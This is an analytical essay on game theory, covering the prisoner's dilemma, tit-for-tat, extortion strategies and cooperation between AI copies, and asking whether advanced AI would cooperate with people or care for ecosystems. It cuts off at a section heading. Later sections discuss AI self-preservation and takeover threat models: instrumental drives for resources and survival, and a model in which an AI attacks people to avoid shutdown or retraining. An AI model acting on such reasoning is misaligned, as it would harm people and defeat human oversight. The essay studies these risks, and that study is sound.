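# Does cooperation beat domination among intelligent agents, and would advanced AI look after ecosystems?

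## The two claims and the terms they depend on

Biologists, economists and philosophers have long asked when an individual gains by helping others and when it gains by pushing them aside. The same question now arises about artificial intelligence (AI), because AI systems have begun to act on their own as well as answer questions. Most systems that act on their own are LLM agents, which are large language models set up to take actions and respond to the results over many steps. Their successors may become far more capable than people, and how they treat people, animals and plants would then matter a great deal.

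Two hopeful claims are easy to confuse here. The cooperation claim is that intelligent agents do better by cooperating than by dominating. The ecosystem claim is that advanced AI would look after forests, fisheries and the rest of the living world. Cooperation means accepting a loss, or giving up a gain, in a way that benefits another agent. Domination means getting one's way by force or threat, against the interests of those who yield.

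Blaise Agüera y Arcas (2025), an AI researcher and vice president at Google, argues for the cooperation claim. In his account, intelligence grows among animals that have to model one another's minds, and evolution selects for fitter groups as well as fitter individuals. Cooperation tends to help both the allies and their group, while a zero-sum contest helps one member at the expense of the rest. He guesses that cooperation is "the more decisive factor", but admits that the same mental skills make new kinds of manipulation and parasitism possible. His guess draws on the view that much of what is new in evolution comes from symbiosis, a lasting close association between different kinds of organism that may help both or help one and harm the other. The Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* reports this view from one of his talks. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and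 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador partly support him. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, they argue that intelligence alone brings no drive to dominate, though they expect machines to obey humans, which is not quite the same as cooperating with them.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom give the main opposing argument. They argue that an optimiser, a system that picks the actions that score highest on some objective, would tend to seek energy, materials and its own continued operation, whatever the objective. These are instrumental goals, meaning they are worth pursuing because they help with many other aims. Other agents may be obstacles to achieving these goals.

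The ecosystem claim has been defended less carefully. The closest argument for it is in Bratton and Agüera y Arcas's *What Is Intelligence?*, a conversation held at the launch of Agüera y Arcas's book of the same name. Agüera y Arcas dismisses the fear that a new kind of entity will replace humanity as "dominance-hierarchy thinking", because older forms of life have generally persisted when new ones arrived. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the claim in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They see the human wish to preserve nature as an accident of human psychology that an AI would probably not share.

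### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists usually approach cooperation through a two-player game called the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation tried such a game on a couple of colleagues in early 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story. A prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor firearms charge. Staying silent counts as cooperation because it helps the accomplice, and confessing is called defection.

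Numbers make the structure easier to see. In the table a higher score is better, and each cell gives the row player's score first.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, cooperating brings 3 and defecting brings 5. If the other player defects, cooperating brings 0 and defecting brings 1. Defecting brings more in both cases, so it is the dominant strategy, meaning one that does at least as well as any other whatever the other players do. (The term does not mean the strategy that wins most often, and it has nothing to do with domination.) If both players reason this way, they get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

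Greater intelligence does not solve the problem, because the argument for defecting requires only that each player know their own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Unselfishness does not solve it either, because the payoffs can represent any goals. An AI system trying to cure malaria and another trying to plant trees could face a prisoner's dilemma over shared computing power.

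Ordinary trade has the same form. In the encyclopedia's example, Bill has a blue cap and wants a red one, and Rose has a red cap and wants a blue one. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3. If they swap, each has 3, and if neither gives up a cap, each has 1. If only one hands over a cap, that person has 0 and the other has 4. Each does better by keeping their own cap, whatever the other does, unless something makes them honor the bargain.

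This simple game is a counterexample to the cooperation claim if the claim means that cooperation is the dominant strategy for intelligent agents. Agüera y Arcas is aware of the difficulty. The abstract of his talk at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center contrasts the cooperation that arises when agents model one another with "the selfish dynamics of classical game theory". He needs a weaker claim that the evidence could in principle support, namely that cooperators tend to prosper under specific conditions. The best-known condition is repeated play, which lets a player reward or punish what the other did earlier. Whether the weaker claim applies to a very powerful AI depends on what the full list of conditions is and whether the AI would meet them.

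Small changes to the rules matter even within a single round. The encyclopedia describes a version in which either player may refuse to play, and both then receive a score between those for mutual defection and mutual cooperation, say 2. Defection is no longer dominant, because refusing is the better response to a defector, but cooperation is not dominant either. If both refuse, neither can do better by changing only their own choice, so both get 2 when mutual cooperation would have given them 3.

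A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. For example, when everyone else drives on the right, a driver who switches to the left gains nothing and risks a collision. An equilibrium can still leave every player worse off than they could be. In the original prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect, though both would do better if both cooperated.

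Biologists use a related idea, the evolutionarily stable strategy, for populations whose members inherit their strategies. Once such a strategy is common, a rare alternative cannot displace it. In a population of defectors who meet at random and never meet twice, each defector scores 1 against another, while a lone cooperator scores 0 and leaves fewer offspring. Defection is therefore stable there, even though everyone would score 3 if all cooperated.

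### The tragedy of the commons

Dilemmas of this kind also arise among the many users of a common-pool resource, such as ocean fish or a village pasture. Many can draw on such a resource, and whatever one user takes leaves less for the rest. In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) imagined a herdsman deciding whether to put one more animal on a pasture open to all. The herdsman keeps the whole gain, which Hardin sets at nearly +1. All the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing, so the one who adds the animal bears only a fraction of −1. He adds it, and so does everyone else, until the pasture fails. Econlib, an economics website, credits this reasoning to the Oxford economist William Forster Lloyd, who asked in 1832 why cattle on English commons were "so puny and stunted".

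Hardin's damage figure is too low to produce the ruin he describes. If an extra animal brings a gain of 1 and does damage of 1, the village as a whole breaks even. Ruin requires damage greater than the gain, which happens once the pasture carries more animals than it can feed. Suppose there are ten herdsmen and each extra animal does damage of 2. An owner who adds one gains 1 and bears 0.2 of damage, so he comes out ahead. When all ten do the same, total damage is 20, each herdsman bears 2 of it, and each ends up 1 worse off than if everyone had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players. The trap exists whenever the damage from an extra animal exceeds the owner's gain but the owner's share of that damage does not.

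Hardin did not think appeals to conscience would stop the herdsmen from overgrazing. He proposed private property where people can fence a resource, and elsewhere taxes and laws, which he described as "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon".

### Hierarchy is not the same as domination

Hardin's phrase shows why domination needs a careful definition. A taxpayer yields to a threat. But if the taxpayer is better off in a world where everybody pays, the threat is not domination, because it does not work against the taxpayer's interests. Enforcement of this sort can make cooperation possible.

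A hierarchy is a lasting ranking in which some agents direct others or take precedence over them, by consent or by force. It can exist without domination, as when a ship's crew freely elects a captain. A protection racket is a hierarchy that involves domination, because the shopkeepers pay for fear of what the gang will do to them if they stop. A street robbery is domination without hierarchy, because it creates no lasting ranking.

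Cooperation and hierarchy can exist side by side, as they do in most firms. Managers assign the work, but an employee who stays late to rescue a colleague's project still gives up their own time for that colleague's benefit. Finding leaders and followers in a group of AI agents would therefore be weak evidence about whether they cooperate. In an interview with Julien Crockett (2025), *Is There Anything "Artificial" About Artificial Intelligence?*, Agüera y Arcas calls it a mistake to place humans at the top of a hierarchy of species, because there is no real top or bottom. He may well be right, but rejecting that hierarchy offers other species little protection, since people have drained many wetlands without first deciding whether they ranked above the animals living there.

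It also matters who benefits from cooperation. Members of a gang that runs a protection racket may work well together to extort others, and the two prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate by keeping quiet about a bank robbery. AI systems could likewise cooperate very well with one another at the expense of everyone else.

### What "looking after" an ecosystem means

People use the phrase "look after ecosystems" for quite different kinds of conduct. Stewardship means managing an ecosystem so that it lasts and thrives, partly for its own sake or for the sake of others besides the manager. Sustainable harvesting is a lower standard. A company with sole rights to a stock of cod may catch only as much as the stock replaces each year, so that it can keep fishing, and still wreck the sea floor in the process. Its restraint also depends on its discount rate, which is how much less it values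 gains for each year it must wait for them. If that rate is high, the company has little reason to leave fish in the water for later.

Stewardship also requires more than leaving nature alone. An AI with no use for a forest might never touch it, but it would do nothing if an imported beetle began killing the trees.

The survival of a form of life is weaker evidence still. In his conversation with Bratton, Agüera y Arcas observes that bacteria gained new places to live, including guts, when larger organisms evolved. But animals did not evolve guts for the bacteria's benefit, and bacteria could flourish on a planet that had lost most of its forests. He grants that the history of life includes die-offs and collapses. His pattern concerns what persists in the long run, so it can hold even if a particular reef or rainforest vanishes.

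Stewardship also involves choosing what to keep. Yudkowsky and Soares note that people rally to protect pandas while the giant earwig dies out unnoticed. They also doubt that most people would insist on preserving, unchanged, the parasites whose larvae eat their way out of living animals. A steward with unfamiliar values might tend an ecosystem carefully and turn it into something no ecologist would recognise.

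### Why the ecosystem claim needs its own argument

Even if cooperators do tend to prosper under the right conditions, that would not settle whether advanced AI would look after forests. When cooperation benefits an agent, it is largely because the other party can respond by returning a favour, withholding one or striking back. A forest cannot make offers or keep agreements, so it is a resource that the agents compete for or share rather than a participant.

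Felling a forest washes away soil and causes floods. This damage falls on whoever lives downstream, whether or not they felled the trees, and trees spared this year can't commit to anything in return next year. A decision-maker can treat the damage much as it treats the weather. Individual organisms sometimes come closer to being players. Many fig trees drop young figs in which wasps have laid eggs without pollinating enough flowers, which kills the wasps' offspring, but no forest has evolved a comparable response to logging.

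Two logging companies could thus cooperate very well with each other while clearing every tree in a forest. They could divide the forest fairly, respect the boundary and share the cost of the roads. Hardin's herdsmen could likewise agree on a limit and stick to it, but they would be protecting their supply of cattle.

Conversely, an AI could look after an ecosystem through domination rather than cooperation. For example, one that valued forests might guard them by force against the people who make a living from felling them.

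Further premises could connect the two claims. People might care about forests and have enough bargaining power for an AI to respect their wishes, or the AI's designers might have given it a concern for nature. Agüera y Arcas suggests a third premise, dependence, when he tells Crockett that humans live in "complex webs of interdependence" with other species and with technologies. But dependence gives an agent a reason to protect only the living things it depends on. The termite, one of his own examples, relies on an organism in its gut to digest wood, and it keeps that organism alive while eating the tree.

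## What game theory proves about when cooperation wins

Cooperation can be the better choice in a prisoner's dilemma when the same two players expect to meet again. The payoffs in the earlier table (5, 3, 1 and 0) determine how likely another meeting must be for this to hold.

For cooperation to hold, the players must not know which round will be the last. Suppose both know that there will be exactly ten. A defection in round ten can't be punished later, so both defect there. Their choices in round nine then can't change what happens in round ten, so both defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, a paper on the repeated game, gives mutual defection as the only equilibrium for any known number of rounds.

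Cooperation becomes possible when each round of a game might be followed by another. Let w be the probability of another round after the current one. The average game then lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds, which is two when w is 1/2 and ten when w is 0.9.

### How likely another round must be

Suppose Ann is playing Ben, and Ben never forgives. He cooperates until Ann defects, and after that he defects for good. If Ann always cooperates, she can expect 3 + 3w + 3w² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − w). If she defects at once, she gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + w/(1 − w) in all. Cooperating is at least as good when

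3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, so w must be at least 1/2. Ann gains 2 by defecting now but loses 2 in each later round, so cooperating does at least as well only if she expects an average of at least one later round.

Suppose Ben plays tit-for-tat instead. He cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever Ann did in the round before. Defecting in every round earns Ann exactly what it earned her against the unforgiving Ben, but she can now do better by alternating between defecting and cooperating, which earns her 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. Steady cooperation would earn her 6 over each pair of rounds instead of 5, but the game may end after she gets the 5 and before she gets the 0. Cooperating is at least as good when 3 + 3w ≥ 5, so w must be at least 2/3. Because Ben forgives, Ann loses less by defecting, so the expected future must be longer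 for cooperation to be worthwhile.

Above these thresholds, two unforgiving players are in a Nash equilibrium, and so are two tit-for-tat players. Both results assume that each player sees what the other did and can hurt the other by defecting. These assumptions may not hold when one player is far stronger than the other.

### Axelrod's tournaments and theorem

The political scientist Robert Axelrod made tit-for-tat famous by running two computer tournaments in which theorists' strategies played the repeated game against one another. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) reports that tit-for-tat, the simplest strategy, won. It had the most total points, although it can never outscore an opponent within a match because it defects only after the opponent has defected.

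Axelrod also proved that when the future matters enough, no strategy, including tit-for-tat, is best against every opponent. If Ben always defects, Ann's best reply is to defect from the first round. If Ben never forgives a defection and w is above 1/2, her best reply starts with cooperation. Ann must choose her first move before she has seen Ben do anything, so no single strategy can be the best reply to both. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* attributes the difficulty of finding a best strategy to the enormous number of possible strategies, but the difficulty arises even with only two possible opponents.

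How well tit-for-tat does therefore depends on who else is playing. Suppose that w = 0.9 and that a large population contains only tit-for-tat players and constant defectors, who meet at random. Two tit-for-tat players expect 30 points each from a match, and two defectors expect 10 each. In a mixed match, the defector expects 14 and the tit-for-tat player 9. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors therefore scores 9 to their 10, and a lone defector among tit-for-tat players scores 14 to their 30, so neither type can displace the other from a small enough start. But tit-for-tat players outscore defectors once they make up more than one seventeenth of the population, or about 6%.

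Mistakes are a greater threat to tit-for-tat. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and they keep taking turns defecting. Each then averages 2.5 a round instead of 3. Nowak describes two repairs that theorists have proposed. A player of generous tit-for-tat sometimes cooperates even after the other has defected. A player of win-stay, lose-shift repeats her last move if it went well and changes it if it went badly. If one of two such players defects by accident, she gets 5 and keeps defecting, while the other gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1, both switch back, and cooperation resumes after two bad rounds.

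Nowak judges win-stay, lose-shift the more robust of the three by various measures. With the payoffs used here, however, a player who deliberately defects once against it gains 2 immediately and loses 2 in the next round, and so comes out slightly ahead whenever the next round might not happen. Against a constant defector, win-stay, lose-shift also keeps returning to cooperation and gets 0 each time.

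### The folk theorem

Even where cooperation is stable, it is one of many stable outcomes. Two players who always defect are in a Nash equilibrium however likely another round is, because neither can gain by being the only one to cooperate. Any player can get at least 1 a round by always defecting. More generally, according to the folk theorem, if w is close enough to 1, every pair of average scores that the players can reach and that gives each of them more than 1 is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium.

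Many of these equilibria are unfair. Suppose Ann and Ben both cooperate in odd-numbered rounds, but in even-numbered rounds Ann defects while Ben cooperates. Ann averages 4 per round and Ben 1.5. Each will defect for good if the other departs from the pattern. Ben would prefer steady cooperation, but if he departs from the pattern he gets only 1 in every later round, so he does best to follow it once w is above about 0.85.

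*Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* cites the folk theorem as showing that repeated interaction can establish cooperation. This is correct, but the theorem also covers constant defection (as a limiting case) and Ann's lopsided bargain. Longer horizons and better reasoning do not select the cooperative equilibrium over the others. Predicting which equilibrium players will reach requires further assumptions about how they learn, what they expect of one another, or how strategies spread through a population.

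### Nowak's five rules

Nowak approaches the question through evolution, using a simpler version of the dilemma in which a cooperator gives another individual a benefit b at a cost c to itself, and a defector gives nothing. Defectors still take over when everyone meets at random and only once. Nowak lists five mechanisms that can reverse this, each with a threshold that b/c has to exceed. The last column of the table assumes b = 5 and c = 1, so b/c = 5.

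| Mechanism | Condition | Meaning of the symbols | If b/c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | b/c > 1/r | r is the probability that helper and recipient share a gene through common descent | r must exceed 1/5 |
| Direct reciprocity | b/c > 1/w | w is the probability that the same two individuals meet again | w must exceed 1/5 |
| Indirect reciprocity | b/c > 1/q | q is the probability of knowing the other's reputation | q must exceed 1/5 |
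| Network reciprocity | b/c > k | k is the average number of neighbours each individual has | k must be below 5 |
| Group selection | b/c > 1 + n/m | n is the maximum size of a group and m is the number of groups | n/m must be below 4 |

Kin selection supports the favour between brothers, whose relatedness r is 1/2, but not between cousins, whose r is 1/8, because a cousin would have to gain more than eight times what the helper loses. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane was using the same arithmetic when he said he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins.

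The rule for direct reciprocity follows from the kind of calculation that Ann made. Two tit-for-tat players gain 5 − 1 = 4 from each other in every round, or 4/(1 − w) over the whole game. A constant defector who meets a tit-for-tat player gains 5 once and nothing afterwards. The first figure is larger when w exceeds 1/5. (In this version of the game the unforgiving player and the tit-for-tat player need the same w. The thresholds of 1/2 and 2/3 came apart because the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 do not reduce to a single cost and a single benefit.)

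Passing this threshold means only that cooperators can keep defectors from spreading once cooperators are common. Nowak gives stricter conditions for cooperators to spread when they are less common. With b/c = 5, w must exceed 1/3 for tit-for-tat players to increase relative to constant defectors when each group starts as half the population. It must exceed 3/7 for a single tit-for-tat player in a finite population of defectors to have a better chance of taking over than chance alone would give, assuming that the game has only a weak effect on fitness. Indirect reciprocity also has a separate condition for each of these three outcomes. For the mechanisms based on kin, networks and groups, a single condition covers all three.

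The network rule comes from Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*. Cooperators in a network can form clusters and help mainly one another, but each gives something up for every neighbour it helps, so the benefit of one act of help has to exceed the total given up to help all of them. Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi (2019), in *Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties*, observe that the rule seems to hold in human experiments, but the models' assumption that people imitate neighbours who are doing better does not. Because the rule may make correct predictions for the wrong reason, it is risky to apply it to agents that learn in some other way.

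The group rule bears on Agüera y Arcas's argument that evolution selects for fitter groups. It comes from a model in Traulsen and Nowak's *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection* (2006). In the model, individuals reproduce within their group, and a group that reaches a certain size can split in two. When one group splits, another dies out. Defectors do better than cooperators inside any mixed group, but groups of cooperators grow and split faster. For selection to favor cooperation, the benefit has to be more than three times the cost with ten groups of at most 20 members, and more than 501 times the cost with two groups of at most 1,000. Selection between groups therefore favors cooperation strongly when there are many small groups, but hardly at all when there are only a few very large ones. The rule assumes weak selection and rare splitting.

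None of the variables in the five rules measures intelligence, but intelligence can change their values. Nowak points out that indirect reciprocity is mentally demanding, because individuals have to keep track of who helped whom and need language to gossip. More intelligent agents might therefore know one another's reputations more often, which would raise q and favour cooperation. They might also get better at faking a good reputation, which would have the opposite effect. The formula doesn't determine which effect would be larger.

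### Extortion

In 2012 two physicists found that a player who understands the repeated game can exploit one who does not. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that Ann can force her average score and Ben's into a fixed relation, whatever Ben does. She can, for instance, make sure that her gain above the mutual-defection score of 1 is three times his:

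Ann's average − 1 = 3 × (Ben's average − 1).

The number 3 here is the extortion factor. Ann needs to remember only the previous round to enforce it. If both cooperated, she cooperates again with probability 11/13. If she cooperated and Ben defected, she cooperates with probability 1/2. If she defected and Ben cooperated, she cooperates with probability 7/26. If both defected, she defects.

The recipe works because, over a long game, Ann must switch from defecting to cooperating as often as she switches back. She stops cooperating after 4/26 of the rounds in which both cooperated and after 13/26 of those in which only she did. She starts again after 7/26 of the rounds in which only Ben cooperated. Let CC, CD and DC be the shares of rounds with these three outcomes, with Ann's move written first. Starts and stops balance when

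4 × CC + 13 × CD = 7 × DC.

When both players' average scores are written in terms of the same shares, this equation becomes the relation Ann wanted. Ben can change how often each outcome occurs, but he cannot change that relation.

If Ben always cooperates, Ann keeps the balance by cooperating in 7 rounds out of 11 and defecting in the other 4. She averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11, or about 3.73, and Ben averages (7 × 3)/11, or about 1.91. Press and Dyson give the same figures. If Ben always defects, Ann soon defects for good and both get 1. Ben's best reply is therefore to cooperate fully, and any gain in his score raises hers by three times as much. In simulations with an extortion factor of 5, Press and Dyson let Ben keep making small changes that raised his score. He ended up cooperating fully every time, averaging 1.59 to Ann's 3.94.

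A longer memory does not help Ben, because any strategy that uses more of the past earns Ann the same score as some strategy that uses only what she remembers. As Ann raises the factor, her best score approaches 13/3, about 4.33, but Ben's best score falls towards 1, where he has no reason to cooperate. A factor of 1 gives a fair relation, and tit-for-tat is one strategy that enforces it.

This is domination in the sense defined earlier. Ann gets her way by threatening to defect, and Ben, unlike the taxpayer, would be better off if she dropped her threat and played tit-for-tat.

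If Ben merely adjusts his play to raise his score, he gives in to Ann. If he realises that she has a strategy and could change it, he can refuse to cooperate, lowering both their scores, until she offers better terms. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Ben's refusal works only if Ann is paying attention. If she has fixed her strategy and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, he only loses points by resisting. Being able to commit to a threat can therefore help a player more than being able to reason about one. When both players understand these strategies, they may agree that each will hold the other's score at 3, and then neither gains by defecting.

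People give in to extortion under some conditions. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against computer programs, some extortionate and some generous. When the game was long enough and the people knew they faced a computer, the extortionate strategy earned more than the generous one. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged above the score for mutual cooperation. Once people had learned the game, they cooperated about as often with the extortionate programs as with the generous ones.

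### Why extorters fail in large populations

In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, the biologists Stewart and Plotkin (2013) found that extortion does very well head to head but poorly in large, evolving populations, where related, generous strategies replace it. Generous players cooperate with others and forgive defection.

This is largely because extorters do badly against each other. If Ann and Ben both insist on three times the other's gain above 1, they can both get their way only if neither gains anything, so both score 1. A generous strategy can enforce the opposite relation. For example, a generous player can make sure that her own shortfall from 3 is three times her opponent's. When two such players meet, both score 3. Solving the two relations together gives the scores when an extorter meets a generous player.

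| Average score of | Against an extorter | Against a generous player |
|---|---|---|
| **Extorter** | 1 | 2.5 |
| **Generous player** | 1.5 | 3 |

The extorter beats the generous player 2.5 to 1.5 when they meet, yet the generous player's score is higher in each column. Which strategy scores higher overall depends on the size of the population. In a population of two, the extorter is ahead. If one extorter and nine generous players all play one another, the extorter still averages 2.5, but the generous players average about 2.83 because eight of their nine matches are with one another. The turning point for this pair of strategies is a population of four. In any larger population, the generous players score more than the extorters, whatever the mix of the two.

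Pushing down an opponent's score helps an extorter more in a tiny population, where that opponent is a large part of the competition, than in a big one, where nearly all of her competitors are playing somebody else. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013), in *Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games*, likewise found that extorters persist in very small populations. In larger ones they do not last, but they can help cooperation get started. A player with the generous strategy from the table averages only about 0.69 against a constant defector, so generosity cannot easily spread among defectors. An extorter among defectors ends up with 1, the same as they do, and gains as soon as anyone begins to cooperate.

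These results support the cooperation claim where many agents compete and successful strategies spread. They support it less if only two or three very capable AI systems ever compete and each mainly tries to stay ahead of the others, since that is closer to the tiny population. The results also depend on stable payoffs. The University of Pennsylvania's *Biologists Find Evolution Favors Strategic Cooperation and Selfishness* reports the same two biologists' later finding that selfish strategies can be more successful in a large, evolving population when the available payoffs vary.

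### Cooperating with a copy of oneself

All of these arguments for cooperation rely on future interactions, on relatives, or on some structure in the population. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies idealised agents that may need none of these to cooperate, because they treat themselves as part of the world they are trying to predict. Most of the team works at Google, and Agüera y Arcas, a senior member, drew on the work in his Harvard talk.

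The simplest case is a single round of the prisoner's dilemma between two exact copies of an AI agent, each of which knows the other is a copy. In the classical analysis both defect, because each takes the other's choice as given. An embedded agent, in the paper's term, counts its own choice as evidence about what the copy will choose. It cooperates because the copy will then almost certainly cooperate too, for a payoff of 3, whereas if it defects, the copy will almost certainly defect too, for a payoff of 1.

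Philosophers have argued over this reasoning for decades. Causal decision theorists object that the agent's choice has no effect on the copy's, and that defecting earns more points whatever the copy does. Evidential decision theorists reply that an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about the world, and that an outcome in which identical agents choose differently is not really available. Meulemans and colleagues side with the evidential view for agents of this kind. Someone who holds the causal view can accept all their mathematics and still deny that cooperating is rational.

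The result depends heavily on what the agent believes. In the paper's example of one-round cooperation, each agent believes that it will cooperate if and only if the other does. A weaker belief can be enough. If the agent thinks the other will match its choice, whatever it is, with probability p, then with the payoffs used here cooperating yields 3p on average and defecting yields 5(1 − p) + p, so cooperating is better when p is above 5/7, or about 71%. At p = 1/2, the agent's choice is no evidence of what the other will choose, and the agent defects.

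Meulemans and colleagues also consider two copies that do not know at first that they are copies. They play many rounds but care only about the current one, so they have no reason to fear later punishment. Each starts by assigning probability α to the other being a copy. If the other is not a copy, each assumes that its strategy was drawn independently from a large set of possible strategies. Because the two are identical and in identical positions, they always make the same move, and each match makes them more confident that they are copies. With the paper's payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, an agent starts to cooperate once it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

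The agent eventually starts cooperating if α is greater than m/(1 + m), where m is the prior probability that a strategy drawn from the stock would go on defecting for ever against a defector. If m is 1/4, α has to exceed 1/5. An agent that starts with α at 0.3 will defect for a while, gradually become convinced by the matching defections that it is facing a copy, and then cooperate for good. If α is 1/5 or less, the two copies defect for ever, which is also an equilibrium of the new kind.

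The paper argues for a high α on grounds of simplicity. A world with two identical agents takes roughly half as long to describe as a world with two different agents of similar complexity, so an agent that prefers simple hypotheses should take the identical case seriously. But in this example, if the players made different moves in even one round, they could not be exact copies, and the argument for cooperating would fail unless the agent also believed they were similar in some looser way.

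The convergence results also require each agent's starting beliefs to give some weight, however small, to the world it actually lives in, including the other agents and their beliefs about it. The paper calls this condition a grain of truth. It is hard to meet because widening one agent's beliefs changes its behaviour, which the other agents' beliefs must then cover as well. Much of the paper is about constructing an ideal agent that meets the condition.

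Meulemans and colleagues prove that in repeated games, agents that treat their own choices as uninformative about everyone else's come to behave approximately as in an ordinary Nash equilibrium. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection, while in a long game it can mean any of the many outcomes the folk theorem allows.

The new route to cooperation therefore works best between agents that have good reason to think they reason alike. Two instances of the same AI model are the obvious case, but according to the paper, agents with different origins may also arrive at similar solutions to similar problems. An AI deciding how to treat a person would usually have less reason to believe they reason alike. If it expected the person to cooperate or defect regardless of its own choice, it would face the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

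## Whether a much stronger agent still gains by cooperating

In the repeated game, Ann has a reason to cooperate only because Ben can punish her for defecting. With the payoffs used so far, a defecting Ann gets 5 points if Ben cooperates and 1 if he defects, so his defection takes 4 points from her each round. Suppose Ann grows stronger, so that his defection takes only d points. Ben still defects in every round after her first defection. If Ann always cooperates, she gets 3 in every round. If she always defects, she gets 5 in the first round and 5 − d in each later one. The same calculation as before shows that cooperating is at least as good when w, the probability of another round, is at least 2/d.

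| What Ben can cost Ann per round (d) | Ann's score per round once Ben retaliates | How likely another round must be for Ann to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | at least 1/2 |
| 3 | 2 | at least 2/3 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | at least 4/5 |
| 2 or less | 3 or more | no probability is high enough |

In the last row, Ann gets at least as much by exploiting Ben when he resists as by cooperating with him when he doesn't, so a longer future can't restore cooperation.

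The loss d counts the same in the sum whether Ben strikes back or stops supplying something Ann wants. If Ann is very strong, she may also be able to get rid of Ben and end the game, which would let her decide how long it lasts.

### Why a stronger agent might hold back

Fighting is risky even for the side that expects to win. Suppose peace is worth 3 to an AI, victory 5 and defeat nothing. The AI then does better by keeping the peace unless its chance of winning is above 60%. War also destroys power stations and factories that the winner might have wanted. But these reasons for restraint weaken as the AI grows stronger, because its chance of winning goes up and the expected damage goes down.

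Trade can keep a strong agent from harming a weaker one it has no reason to fear. People are far stronger than honeybees, yet beekeepers house them, feed them when food is short and treat them for mites. They do this because honey sells and growers want their crops pollinated, not because bees can sting.

This protection extends only as far as the bees are useful. A farmer who rents hives for an orchard may still plough up the bank where wild bees nest, and a cheap pollinating machine would remove the reason to rent the hives. Some people plant flowers for wild bees because they care about the bees, with no crop in mind. Greater strength alone would not give an AI a similar concern.

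### Turning a conflict into trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that the law could make trade between people and AI valuable enough to prevent a war. They consider an AI that has goals in conflict with people's and can anticipate what people will do. It is moderately powerful, so people can't be sure of switching it off, but it can't be sure of winning a fight.

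In the model, each side either attacks or ignores the other. An attack is an attempt to disable the other side permanently. People's attacks include shutting the AI down or retraining it to have different goals. Each cell of the table lists people's score first.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores people |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **People ignore the AI** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

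These payoffs rest on four assumptions:

- A successful attacker can use the resources that the other side would have consumed.
- Attacks have costs, including weapons, collateral damage and the risk of a counterattack.
- Attacking is better than being attacked and having to defend.
- A war in which both sides attack destroys more than a one-sided attack.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack and get 1,000, although each could have had 3,000. Salib and Goldstein say the result depends on how the payoffs compare, not on the exact numbers. They admit that different assumptions about the payoffs could produce a different game.

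Their explanation for why people would attack starts from current law, under which an AI belongs to the company that made it. The company gains by replacing an AI whose goals only partly match the company's, while everyone else bears much of the risk that the AI fights back. Threatening to punish the AI would not deter it, because it already expects to be shut down and has nothing more to lose. A right not to be switched off would not be reliable either, because people could not credibly promise to honour it as AI became more capable, and it benefits the AI only at people's expense.

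Salib and Goldstein propose that AIs instead have the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for basic wrongs. Companies already have these rights, and Salib and Goldstein note in a summary for the Institute for Law & AI that nation-states do too.

A contract in which both sides promised never to attack would be worthless, because a breach would leave nobody able to sue. Small bargains avoid this problem. People might give an AI some computing power to use for its own ends in exchange for a cure for a cancer. If one side cheats, the other loses only a little and can still go to court. Each exchange leaves both better off, so the value of peace keeps growing. An AI with property also has something a court can take away, which makes fines and other penalties effective.

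Suppose future trade adds T to each side's score in the payoffs above when neither attacks. If the other side is peaceful, peace brings 3,000 + T and attacking brings 5,000, so peace is better once T exceeds 2,000. But trade does nothing for a side under attack, which still gets 1,000 by fighting and 0 by not fighting. Mutual attack therefore remains an equilibrium however large T is, and each side needs some confidence that the other will hold back. If T is 3,000, holding back is worthwhile when the other side is at least 50% likely to do the same. If T is 5,000, 25% is enough.

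### When one side stops needing the other

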